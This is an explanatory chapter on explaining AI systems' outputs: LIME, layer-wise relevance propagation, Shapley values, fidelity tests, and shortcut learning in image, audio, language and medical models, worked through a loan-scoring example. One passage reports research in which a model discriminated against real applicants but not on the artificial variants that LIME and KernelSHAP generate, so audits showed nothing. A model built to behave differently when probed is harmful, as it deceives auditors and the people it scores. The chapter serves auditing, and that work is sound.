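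Explaining one output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 variants of the input, took under three seconds on a laptop of the time. Explaining an image classifier's output took about ten minutes per picture. Computers are faster now, but the time still depends mainly on how many times the model is run.

Methods that use only the function's slope at the point of interest can miss an important input. Sarpong and Commey give the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Suppose x is the share of payments an applicant has missed and f(x) is the applicant's score. The score is 0 for an applicant who has missed none and about 0.993 for one who has missed all of them. The slope at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has levelled off, so a slope-based explanation of the second applicant's score would suggest that missed payments hardly matter. A response curve would show the score rising from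 0 to 0.993 as missed payments increase.

### Passing the score back through a network

If the system is a neural network and the analyst has access to its internals, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can score every input at once. It starts from the output and divides it among the units of the layer before, in proportion to what each one contributed. It then does the same for each earlier layer until it reaches the inputs. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives a common form of the rule:

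R_i = Σ_j [ z_i w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) ] · R_j

R_j is the relevance that unit j has received, z_i is the activity of unit i, w_ij is the weight of the connection between them, and z_j is the total that arrives at unit j. The small number ε, 0.001 in that paper, prevents division by a number close to zero. Apart from the effects of ε and any constant terms in the network, the rule passes on all the relevance each unit receives. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

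For example, a small network might score an applicant who has 1 missed payment and 2 open loans. The first hidden unit computes missed payments + 2 × open loans, which is 5. The second computes 2 × missed payments + open loans, which is 4. The score is 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9.

Working backwards, the method assigns 0.5 of the score to the first unit and 0.4 to the second. Missed payments supplied 1 of the first unit's 5 and loans supplied 4, so they receive 0.1 and 0.4 respectively. Each supplied half of the second unit's 4, so each receives 0.2. The totals are 0.3 for missed payments and 0.6 for loans, which add up to 0.9.

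Multiplying each input by the slope of the score gives the same result here: 1 × 0.3 and 2 × 0.3. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that basic LRP is roughly equivalent to this in networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. The method then implicitly compares each input with zero, so an applicant with no missed payments would get a relevance of 0 for missed payments, even if a clean record is the strongest part of the application.

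Zednik treats the resulting heatmaps, which highlight the most relevant inputs, as fine-grained answers to what-questions. He suggests that operators can use them to find the likely cause of a suspicious output. If a risk score looks far too high, a badly formatted date of birth with high relevance is a more likely cause than a misspelled surname with low relevance. Determining whether the highlighted parts of an image depict something in the world requires environmental explanation.

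LRP is fast, but setting it up takes skill. It comes in several versions, some of which favour evidence for the output over evidence against it. According to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), their main drawback is that users have to adjust the settings, or mix the rules, for each dataset. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes LRP easier to apply to new kinds of network by running it on the record of operations that software such as PyTorch already keeps for training.

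### Shapley values, worked by hand

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. In feature attribution, the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. Imagine revealing the applicant's details one at a time and updating the expected score after each. Every input gets credit for the change it brings. Since the credit can depend on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

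φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. There are d inputs, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who never changes v gets nothing, and when two games are combined by adding their scores, each member's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

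The proof takes v as given, but for an AI system somebody has to choose it. To compute an expected score when some inputs are unknown, the analyst has to fill in values for them. The interventional version draws these values from the whole population, whatever the known inputs are, while the conditional version draws them only from people who share the known inputs. Some papers call the interventional version "marginal" and the conditional version "observational".

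In the loan system, the score is 0.2 + 0.5 × postcode flag, where the flag is 1 for postcode A and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the lender also keeps each applicant's birthplace on file, with zero weight in the score. Half the applicants have the flag, half are foreign-born, and 80% of the foreign-born have the flag. Among 100 applicants, that makes:

| | Postcode A (score 0.7) | Elsewhere (score 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
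| Foreign-born | 40 | 10 |
| Born in the country | 10 | 40 |

The mean score is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. A foreign-born applicant from postcode A scores 0.7, so there is 0.25 to share out. The two versions expect these scores as the lender learns more:

| What is known | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Postcode only | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Birthplace only | 0.45 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 |
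| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The interventional and conditional versions differ only in the third row. The interventional version treats the applicant as foreign-born but still draws the postcode from all 100 applicants, half of whom have the flag. The conditional version draws it from the 50 foreign-born applicants, 40 of whom have the flag.

With two inputs there are two orders. For the interventional version:

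- Postcode first: postcode gets 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25, then birthplace gets 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.
- Birthplace first: birthplace gets 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, then postcode gets 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25.
- Average: postcode 0.25, birthplace 0.

For the conditional version:

- Postcode first: postcode gets 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25, then birthplace gets 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.
- Birthplace first: birthplace gets 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15, then postcode gets 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1.
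- Average: postcode (0.25 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.175, birthplace (0 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.075.

Both pairs add up to 0.25, as they should. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that, for a linear score, each interventional value is the input's weight times its distance from the mean. Checking the interventional pair this way gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for postcode and 0 × (1 − 0.5) = 0 for birthplace.

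The interventional values reflect how the function uses its inputs. Changing the birthplace on the form would not change the output, so birthplace gets 0. The conditional values also reflect the fact that foreign-born applicants mostly live in postcode A. If people moved until birthplace and postcode were unrelated, the conditional values would become 0.25 and 0, even though the system had not changed.

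Either pair can mislead. An applicant who sees 0.075 next to "birthplace" will probably think, wrongly, that the system counts it against them. One who sees 0 may think, also wrongly, that foreign-born applicants score as well as everyone else, though an auditor can check that by comparing the two groups' scores.

Neither pair of numbers shows that postcode is related to repayment, because the calculation used only the scoring formula and the make-up of the applicants, not repayment records. For the same applicants, the numbers would be the same even if the lender's records were unreliable.

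### Choosing a version and reporting it

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared the two versions on loan data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds, to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value, once with each version. They then replaced up to ten inputs with their average values, one at a time in ranked order, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The paper shows this in a graph but gives no single figure for the difference.

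The experiment's design almost guaranteed that the interventional version would do better, because in a model of this kind, resetting an input to its mean changes the log odds by exactly its interventional Shapley value. Real applicants also can't set their age to the average. But the experiment does illustrate a practical drawback of the conditional version, which can lead people to change things that the model ignores.

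Chen and colleagues also show the birthplace effect in real data. They trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not use body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit, but the conditional version gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model used.

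But in their last experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional values recovered more of the 40 than interventional values did. A biologist wants to learn about the genes and doesn't care which of several correlated ones a particular model picked. Even there, conditional values may not be worth the trouble. They took six hours to compute on a laptop, while a different model that spread its weight across correlated genes took seconds to fit and did about as well with interventional values.

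The interventional version is therefore the sensible default for an input-output explanation. The main argument against it is that it runs the system on combinations of inputs that never occur. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier researchers who preferred the conditional version in risk management for this reason. The objection matters little for the loan formula, where all four combinations exist and the function is simple. It matters more for a complex model with closely related inputs, because nobody knows how the model will treat an applicant who could not exist.

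Users often leave this choice to their software without noticing. TreeSHAP, a widely used program for explaining models made of decision trees, offers both versions, and its recent releases default to the interventional one, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). A report that says only "we used SHAP" therefore doesn't specify which question it addressed. *DynSHAP* (2026) describes the two questions as what the model would predict if someone intervened on the input and what it would predict for a realistic case with that input.

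Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that covers the version, the comparison group, the number of samples and the results of fidelity tests. In their one-paragraph sample entry for a credit model, the values are interventional and exact, the comparison group is 1,000 records from the training data, and two of the 14 inputs, income and debt-to-income ratio, have a correlation of 0.71.

That would suit an auditor, but most applicants wouldn't understand it. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that the provider state in ordinary language how stable an explanation is and which conclusions the reader may draw from it. They argue that feature attributions are informative only about sufficiently simple models, and that the reader can't tell from the attribution whether the model is simple enough.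 For the worked case, a card might read: "Your postcode raised your score by 0.25 compared with the average applicant. Your birthplace had no effect. These figures do not show whether people in your postcode repay less often."

### What each method costs

| Method | What it takes | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Documentation and the help of a creator | Always; often enough for an operator |
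| Response curve | One run of the system for each point and each person | A few inputs matter and someone wants to try out changes |
| LIME | Thousands of runs for each case, but no access to the inside | The system is a black box with many inputs, and a rough list will do |
| LRP | About one backward pass through the network for each case, access to the inside, and skill in choosing rules | The system is a neural network with a great many inputs |
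| Shapley values | A number of combinations that doubles with every input, unless the analyst samples them or the model allows a shortcut | The shares have to add up to the score |

Calculating Shapley values exactly stops being practical at about 20 inputs, which require more than a million combinations. TreeSHAP uses a shortcut that makes exact calculation practical for decision trees. For other systems, analysts use a sampling method called KernelSHAP, which is LIME's regression with a particular set of weights in place of the distance-based ones. The conditional version of Shapley values takes even more computation, because the analyst also has to estimate how the inputs depend on each other.

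### Checking fidelity

An explanation can be clear and plausible but wrong about the system. Most tests of an explanation's fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, compare the explanation with what the system does when something changes.

A deletion test replaces the values of the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes a lot. In the worked case, replacing the applicant's postcode with one drawn at random from all applicants lowers the score by 0.25 on average, and replacing the birthplace does nothing. The interventional Shapley values match these results exactly. But if the replacement postcode is drawn only from foreign-born applicants, the average drop is 0.1. A deletion test therefore depends on the same choice of replacement values as the Shapley values it is supposed to check, and a report should state how the tester chose them.

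The size of the drop can also mislead if the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data, because the model may simply be behaving erratically. One remedy is to remove the inputs from the training data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy it loses. This takes a lot of computation, and it tests a different model from the one in use.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values on five datasets, including credit and fraud data. No version scored best on every measure. On the deletion score, where lower is better, filling missing inputs with zeros scored 0.11 and filling them with averages scored 0.19. The standard errors were 0.08 and 0.13, so even that gap could be due to chance. In the same study, 37 people completed 3,735 case reviews. The technical scores poorly predicted whether reviewers found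 an explanation clear or felt confident in their decision. A good fidelity score is evidence that an explanation matches f, but the explanation should still be tested with the people who will use it.

Fidelity tests can also contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a system refuses anyone who lives in postcode A or has missed a payment, and both are true of an applicant. The explanation "because of the postcode" fails a deletion test, because the system still refuses the applicant when the postcode is removed. But it passes a test of whether the named input is enough, because the system also refuses when only the postcode is kept.

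Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tests check different claims, and that which claim an explanation makes must depend on the setting. If the applicant will take the explanation to mean "you would have got the loan with another address", the deletion test is the right one, and the explanation should fail it.

Another check is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and regenerate the explanation. If the explanation looks much the same, it can't have depended on what the network learned. Sarpong and Commey describe how guided backpropagation, once a popular way to make heatmaps, failed this test on image classifiers, while LRP with the ε rule passed. Their summary has no such result for LIME or SHAP. Passing is only weak evidence that an explanation is right, because it can change with the weights and still be wrong about them.

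Methods that rely on random samples should also give nearly the same answer each time they are run on the same input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified the sampling step as a source of uncertainty in LIME. The simplest check is to run the method several times with different random seeds and see whether the top few inputs stay the same. If they don't, more samples will help, but slowly. Halving the error in Shapley values estimated from randomly drawn orders takes about four times as many samples. Comparing the explanations for a few almost identical applicants is also useful, since two people whose incomes differ by a pound should not get opposite reasons.

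None of this fully protects against a dishonest provider. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which a model discriminated against real people but not on the artificial variants that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations showed no sign of discrimination. Anyone with reason to suspect a provider should also test the system on real records.

### When two methods disagree

Explanations of the same prediction often disagree. In a study of six attribution methods and four tasks, cited by Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between such explanations was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were always identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

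Some of these differences arise because the methods measure different things. Even in the one-line loan formula, the postcode's contribution has three correct values. It adds 0.5 compared with living elsewhere, which is what LIME would return if "off" meant any other postcode. It adds 0.25 compared with the average applicant, and its conditional share is 0.175. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same inputs, compare with the same reference and fill in missing inputs the same way. The next step is to measure each method's sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these steps counts as a real disagreement.

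Agreement between methods does not guarantee that they are right either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 features inside a language model with SHAP and two other methods, then altered the features to measure their actual effects. In the simpler of its two set-ups, all three methods gave the same result. Their scores had a correlation of 0.256 with how much each feature mattered, and −0.054 with whether it pushed the output up or down, which is no better than guessing. When an input matters to someone's decision, it is worth changing that input and comparing the system's outputs, which takes two runs for the postcode.

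## Finding which features of the world the behaviour follows

If changing the postcode changes the score, the system uses the postcode, but this doesn't show that the postcode has anything to do with repayment. The first lender's evidence for that link was its accurate records, which showed a default rate of 70% in postcode A and 20% elsewhere. Suppose the rate in postcode A was so high because a large local employer had closed. If the employer reopens and the default rate there falls to 30%, the system will still return 0.7.

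The input-output explanation of a refusal is still true, but the environmental explanation, that the score reflects how people in postcode A repay, is now false. If the score followed repayment, it would now be 0.3 and the applicant would get the loan. The environmental explanation now holds only as a claim about the past, that the system returns 0.7 because of what borrowers did while the employer was closed.

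The lender may not notice the change for years, because it refuses everyone from postcode A and so makes no new loans there that could reveal it. To find out, it would have to follow its older loans, get figures from other lenders, or approve a few applicants it would normally refuse.

### Five steps for testing an explanation

An environmental explanation contains one claim about the system and another about the world, and either can be wrong while the other is right. The steps below test both claims, starting before the employer reopens, when a loan officer thinks the score follows job losses.

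1. **Propose a feature of the world.** The loan officer's proposal is that applicants score 0.7 because they lost their jobs at the employer. This is specific enough for someone who has never seen the system to check whether an applicant has the feature.
2. **Check that the feature goes with the outcome in the training data.** Of 100 past borrowers in postcode A, 80 had worked for the employer, and 64 of those defaulted. Of the other 20, 6 defaulted. The rates are 80% and 30%, so job loss does go with default.
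3. **Break the feature's link with its rivals.** Most of the people who lost their jobs also lived in postcode A, so the records can't show which of the two the score follows. The officer needs cases where they come apart, such as a former employee who lives in the next postcode and a retired teacher who lives in postcode A.
4. **See whether the output follows the feature.** The former employee scores 0.2 and the teacher scores 0.7. The officer was right about why people defaulted but wrong about the system. The score follows the address, which went with default because most borrowers there had lost their jobs.
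5. **Check that the relation still holds where the system is used.** While the employer is closed, recent repayments in postcode A match the score. After it reopens, they don't.

A one-line table is enough to show that only the postcode matters, so the third and fourth steps are hardly necessary here. They become essential when a system has hundreds of inputs or takes photographs as input. They require only the ability to submit test cases, while the second and fifth need records of what happened in the world. An applicant with access to an online form could discover that the score follows the postcode, but not whether people in a particular postcode repay less often.

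The tests matter most for finding shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but are not what the system is supposed to detect. Researchers often call a system that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them. The questions and the faces normally came together, so the only way to tell which one Hans was following was to separate them.

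### Putting a name to what a heatmap highlights

For a system that takes in images, the proposed feature often comes from a heatmap. Zednik argues that a heatmap can be used to answer a why-question if the highlighted parts together "look like" a recognisable feature of the environment. In his example, a network labels an image "2" and the highlighted pixels resemble a handwritten 2, so the answer is that the network gave that output because the image depicts a 2.

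He expects that a heatmap for the network in the tank story would have highlighted something like clouds. Nobody can check this, because the story is probably a legend. Even if it were true, the network might have measured the brightness of the whole photograph, and the highlighted pixels could then have been scattered across the image without forming a recognisable shape.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older type of image classifier, called a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The two were about equally good at recognising horses, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%. But the heatmaps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while some of those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted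 a copyright tag in the bottom left corner of the photograph.

About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which the people who set up the benchmark had not noticed. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the neural network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

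The heatmap suggested that the classifier was using the tag, but the edits are much stronger evidence. A heatmap shows which part of the image the classifier used, and the highlighted corner could have contained something besides the tag. The tag can't explain every "horse" output, because most of the horse photographs didn't have one. In many of those, the classifier relied on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition.

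Sometimes a single unusual photograph separates features that usually appear together, without any editing. The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

Zednik acknowledges that the "look like" test fails when a system has learned a feature that people don't recognise or have no name for. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, treat this as a problem of translation and illustrate it with a spam filter. If the filter's only input records whether an email contains the word "money", the translation is trivial. If the filter uses a number computed from the whole text, that number may rise and fall with the word "money", but somebody has to discover this. If the number matches no term that anyone uses to describe emails, no translation exists.

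When heatmaps fail, Zednik suggests simpler approximations, such as LIME's. These help when the system's function is too complicated, but not when it depends on a feature that has no name, because the analyst has to choose in advance which features appear in LIME's formula. An analyst can still collect examples of an unnamed feature, remove it and see whether the output changes. But if neither a loan officer nor an applicant can recognise the feature, the officer can't check whether it still correlates with repayment, and the applicant can't dispute it.

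### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspected

All five steps depend on somebody proposing the right feature, and people can easily miss it. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through heatmaps for all 20 types of object in the collection and still missed one in their own neural network. They found it only with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), a method that groups similar heatmaps. For aeroplanes, one group had high relevance at the edges of the image. The researchers had made the photographs square by repeating their border pixels, and in aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

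Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know about it. They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each case they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then measured how much each model relied on the planted signal:

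spurious score = P(model gives the linked class after the signal is added | it gave another class before).

They counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. The loan system would score 1 for postcode A, because changing the postcode to A turns every approval into a refusal.

The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted signal. On their similarity scale, two random images score close to 0, and anything above 0.75 is a close match. For faulty models that judged bone age from a tag on hand X-rays, four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. For normal models, which ignored the tag, the heatmaps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it. Guided backpropagation had the best score for faulty models and the worst for normal ones.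 None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave a faulty model a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions. Any of three kinds of explanation lowered the median to 3, which is still not a rejection. Among participants who had been warned, only those using TCAV gave a faulty model a median below 3 (it was 2). TCAV measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user specifies in advance, so it is most useful to someone who already suspects a particular shortcut.

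One of the study's measures was harsh because it simulated an unknown shortcut by comparing heatmaps of images without the planted signal, where there was nothing to highlight. By contrast, Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag by looking at photographs that had it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether an explanation method can detect an unknown shortcut, and concludes more hopefully that some methods may be effective.

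More recent work combines explanations from many cases and describes what they have in common. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound. For each kind, they trained one model on recordings that also contained a second sound, such as laughter with applause, and another on recordings without it. Their method extracts the moments that most influenced the classifier and has six audio-language models describe them. A text model then finds recurring descriptions within each class, and the method keeps those supported by at least three of the audio-language models.

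Four of the five classifiers trained with a second sound had learned to rely on it. The clearest case was the classifier for liquids, trained on recordings that also contained women's speech. Its recall, averaged over liquid and non-liquid recordings, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the speech was absent. The method identified three of the four shortcuts as laughter, male speech and speaking. For the fourth, wind in recordings of birds, it produced only the description "continuous sound", so someone would have to listen to the clips to find out what the sound was.

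This is better than looking at heatmaps one by one, but the researchers knew which word to look for. For a classifier trained without laughter, the descriptions for applause included "explosion", "beep" and "crowd noise". "Explosion" was a mistaken description of a burst of clapping. The beep probably came from music cut off abruptly, and the crowd noise was real. An investigator who didn't already know the shortcut would have to test all of these.

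### A feature can go with the label without being used

The fifth classifier in the audio study was trained on recordings of dogs that also contained a clock. It could have used the clock to identify dogs, but it recognised them about equally well with or without the clock, and the method correctly reported that the classifier did not rely on it.

An environmental explanation therefore can't stop at the training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. This reflects how people wrote the examples and doesn't show that any particular model relies on the word.

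Their automated procedure closely matches the first four steps. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The procedure keeps a pattern only if it correlates with the same label in two separate parts of the training data. It then checks examples where the pattern points to the wrong label, to see whether the classifier chooses that label unusually often. Finally, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the meaning, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for the label falls. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is unchanged.

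The researchers applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models they had trained on the same sentence pairs. The procedure confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which was unaffected by patterns linked to contradiction that BERT relied on. No description of the shared training data could have explained this difference. On a separate task, judging whether a review is positive or negative, the procedure found patterns that correlated with the label, but the model used none of them.

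The default procedure can fail to separate the effects of different patterns. If an example contains several of the patterns, the procedure removes them all together, so each can get credit for a shift that another one caused. For a task on toxic comments, the researchers also ran a stricter version that removes one pattern and keeps the others. An examiner who needs to know whether a system uses one specific feature should insist on the stricter version.

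### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported AI systems that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such systems to find out what they had learned.

Like the earlier groups, they combined two collections of images. The positive cases were 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and the negative cases were 112,120 X-rays from a single hospital in the United States. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, whether or not it was related to disease.

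DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts, and tested models trained on each dataset with images from the other. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. On new images from the same sources as the training data, the AUCs were above 0.99. On images from the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.70 in one direction and 0.76 in the other, so the Spanish data had not solved the shortcut problem.

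A drop like this doesn't prove that a model relies on shortcuts. X-rays that appear in publications may show unusually clear signs of disease, so the models might have learned real signs that are rarer in ordinary patients. The researchers therefore repeated the test, counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, as it did when they tried simpler models.

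Heatmaps often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. These markers differed in style between the collections. When the researchers swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image, the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image it fell only slightly and stayed near 99%, so the model must also have used other features.

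Pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a model, so the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. These figures come from a single pair of images, but the control is worth copying because, without it, researchers can't tell whether a model relies on the marker or reacts to any change.

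A model can also pass a test at a new hospital by using a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images in both datasets, and that networks can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays taken at other hospitals. If more men than women have the disease, a model could use sex to predict it in both places without detecting any sign of illness. Testing on new data is therefore a good way to catch relations that don't hold there, but it can't show which relation the model uses.

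DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent". At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

Some later researchers have looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that test whether the positive and negative X-rays in a dataset differ in sharpness or contrast. They found both differences in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The models could miss shortcuts they weren't built to detect, such as a difference in patients' positions.

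Shortcut learning has also remained a problem since the pandemic. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, describes it as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models, and points out that adding more data doesn't necessarily help. The pipeline gives developers statistics about their X-rays and picks out some for people to check by hand.

### A true relation that is unsafe to act on

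The copyright tag and the side markers had no real connection to horses or disease. A system can also be dangerous when it follows a relation that is real and accurately recorded.

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the systems learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the records because hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk below that of other patients.

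Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma rule too, and they knew ways to correct it. But they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, and this worried them. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, for instance, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home.

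Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with records of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. Their model had a separate curve for each of its 46 features, so a doctor could see how age or asthma changed the predicted risk. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for a logistic regression. The curve for asthma again showed a lower risk. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care.

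In Zednik's terms, f matches f'. The records were accurate, and the model would probably do well at any other hospital that treated asthma patients the same way. The model becomes unsafe when a hospital uses the score to decide who gets that treatment. Sending asthma patients home because of a low score would take away the care that made their risk low. The fifth step therefore has to include the harder question of whether the relation will still hold once people act on the output.

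Whether the model needs repair depends on what its score is used for. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to predict how many patients will die under the usual care, which includes intensive treatment for asthma. The abstract of *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, gives the missing condition, which is that people with asthma have a lower risk, but only if they receive quick and aggressive treatment.

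Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Both repairs depend on medical knowledge from outside the data. The records contain few people with asthma who did not get intensive care, so they are a poor guide to how much higher the risk should be. The explanation shown with the score should also include the reason asthma lowers it. "Asthma lowered this patient's risk score" is true but could mislead a hurried doctor, so it is much safer to add that past patients with asthma went straight to intensive care.

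### Does explaining a model explain the world?

Researchers learned something about hospitals from an environmental explanation of the pneumonia model. Philosophers disagree about how much explaining the model contributes to such discoveries.

Renftle and colleagues take the sceptical side. They imagine Alice, an email user who asks several questions about her spam filter, including how it distinguishes spam from other email and what really distinguishes the two. They argue that explanation algorithms can help only with the first question, by representing the filter as a simple function of features that Alice understands. The correct answer to the second doesn't depend on the filter, because the filter doesn't determine what counts as spam.

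They also say that Alice cannot learn from these algorithms why the filter classified a particular email as spam. In their view, the answer includes how people collected the training data and chose the type of model, but someone can compute a feature attribution without knowing any of that. The example of the two lenders fits this view, since their feature attributions would be the same even though only one had sound records.

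In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge agrees that the immediate target of an explanation algorithm is a model, but says the ultimate aim depends on the setting. In medical practice it may be to save lives, and in law it may be to establish who is responsible. In science, he argues, it is to understand the phenomenon that the model predicts.

Boge describes three ways a successful model might help scientists understand a phenomenon. They might explain how the model makes its predictions and so learn a new method for studying the phenomenon themselves. They might use explanation tools to find out which variables the model relies on, then build a separate theory that makes the same predictions and also explains them. Or they might learn about the phenomenon directly from the model, without explaining the model at all. Boge cites work in physics that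 follows the second route, but he warns that it used well-understood benchmark data and that doing the same with new data may be much harder.

Renftle and colleagues are right that an explanation of a model is not by itself evidence about the world. A doctor given a perfect explanation of the COVID-19 models would mostly have learned how two collections of X-rays differed. But Boge is also right that such an explanation can suggest what to investigate. The asthma curve raised the question of why patients with asthma survived more often, though answering it required knowing how hospitals treated them.

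Boge does have a practical disagreement with Zednik's approach. He thinks the ultimate aim of an explanation depends on the setting in which people use the system, rather than on who asks. An economist and a loan officer could both ask why postcode A scores 0.7. The economist wants to understand why people default and could learn much from the employer's closure, even if the lender scrapped the system. The loan officer has to decide about an applicant today and needs to know that the employer has reopened.

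## Explaining a system to the people who run it and act on its outputs

A teller who enters a loan application and a loan officer who decides on it may see the same score, but Zednik holds that the teller, as operator, asks a what-question and the officer, as executor, asks a why-question. The teller's needs become less simple if the lender also expects tellers to notice when the system stops working properly. Nearly all of the many experiments on executors used input-output explanations, so Zednik's claim about executors is hard to test.

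### Entering inputs and tracing errors

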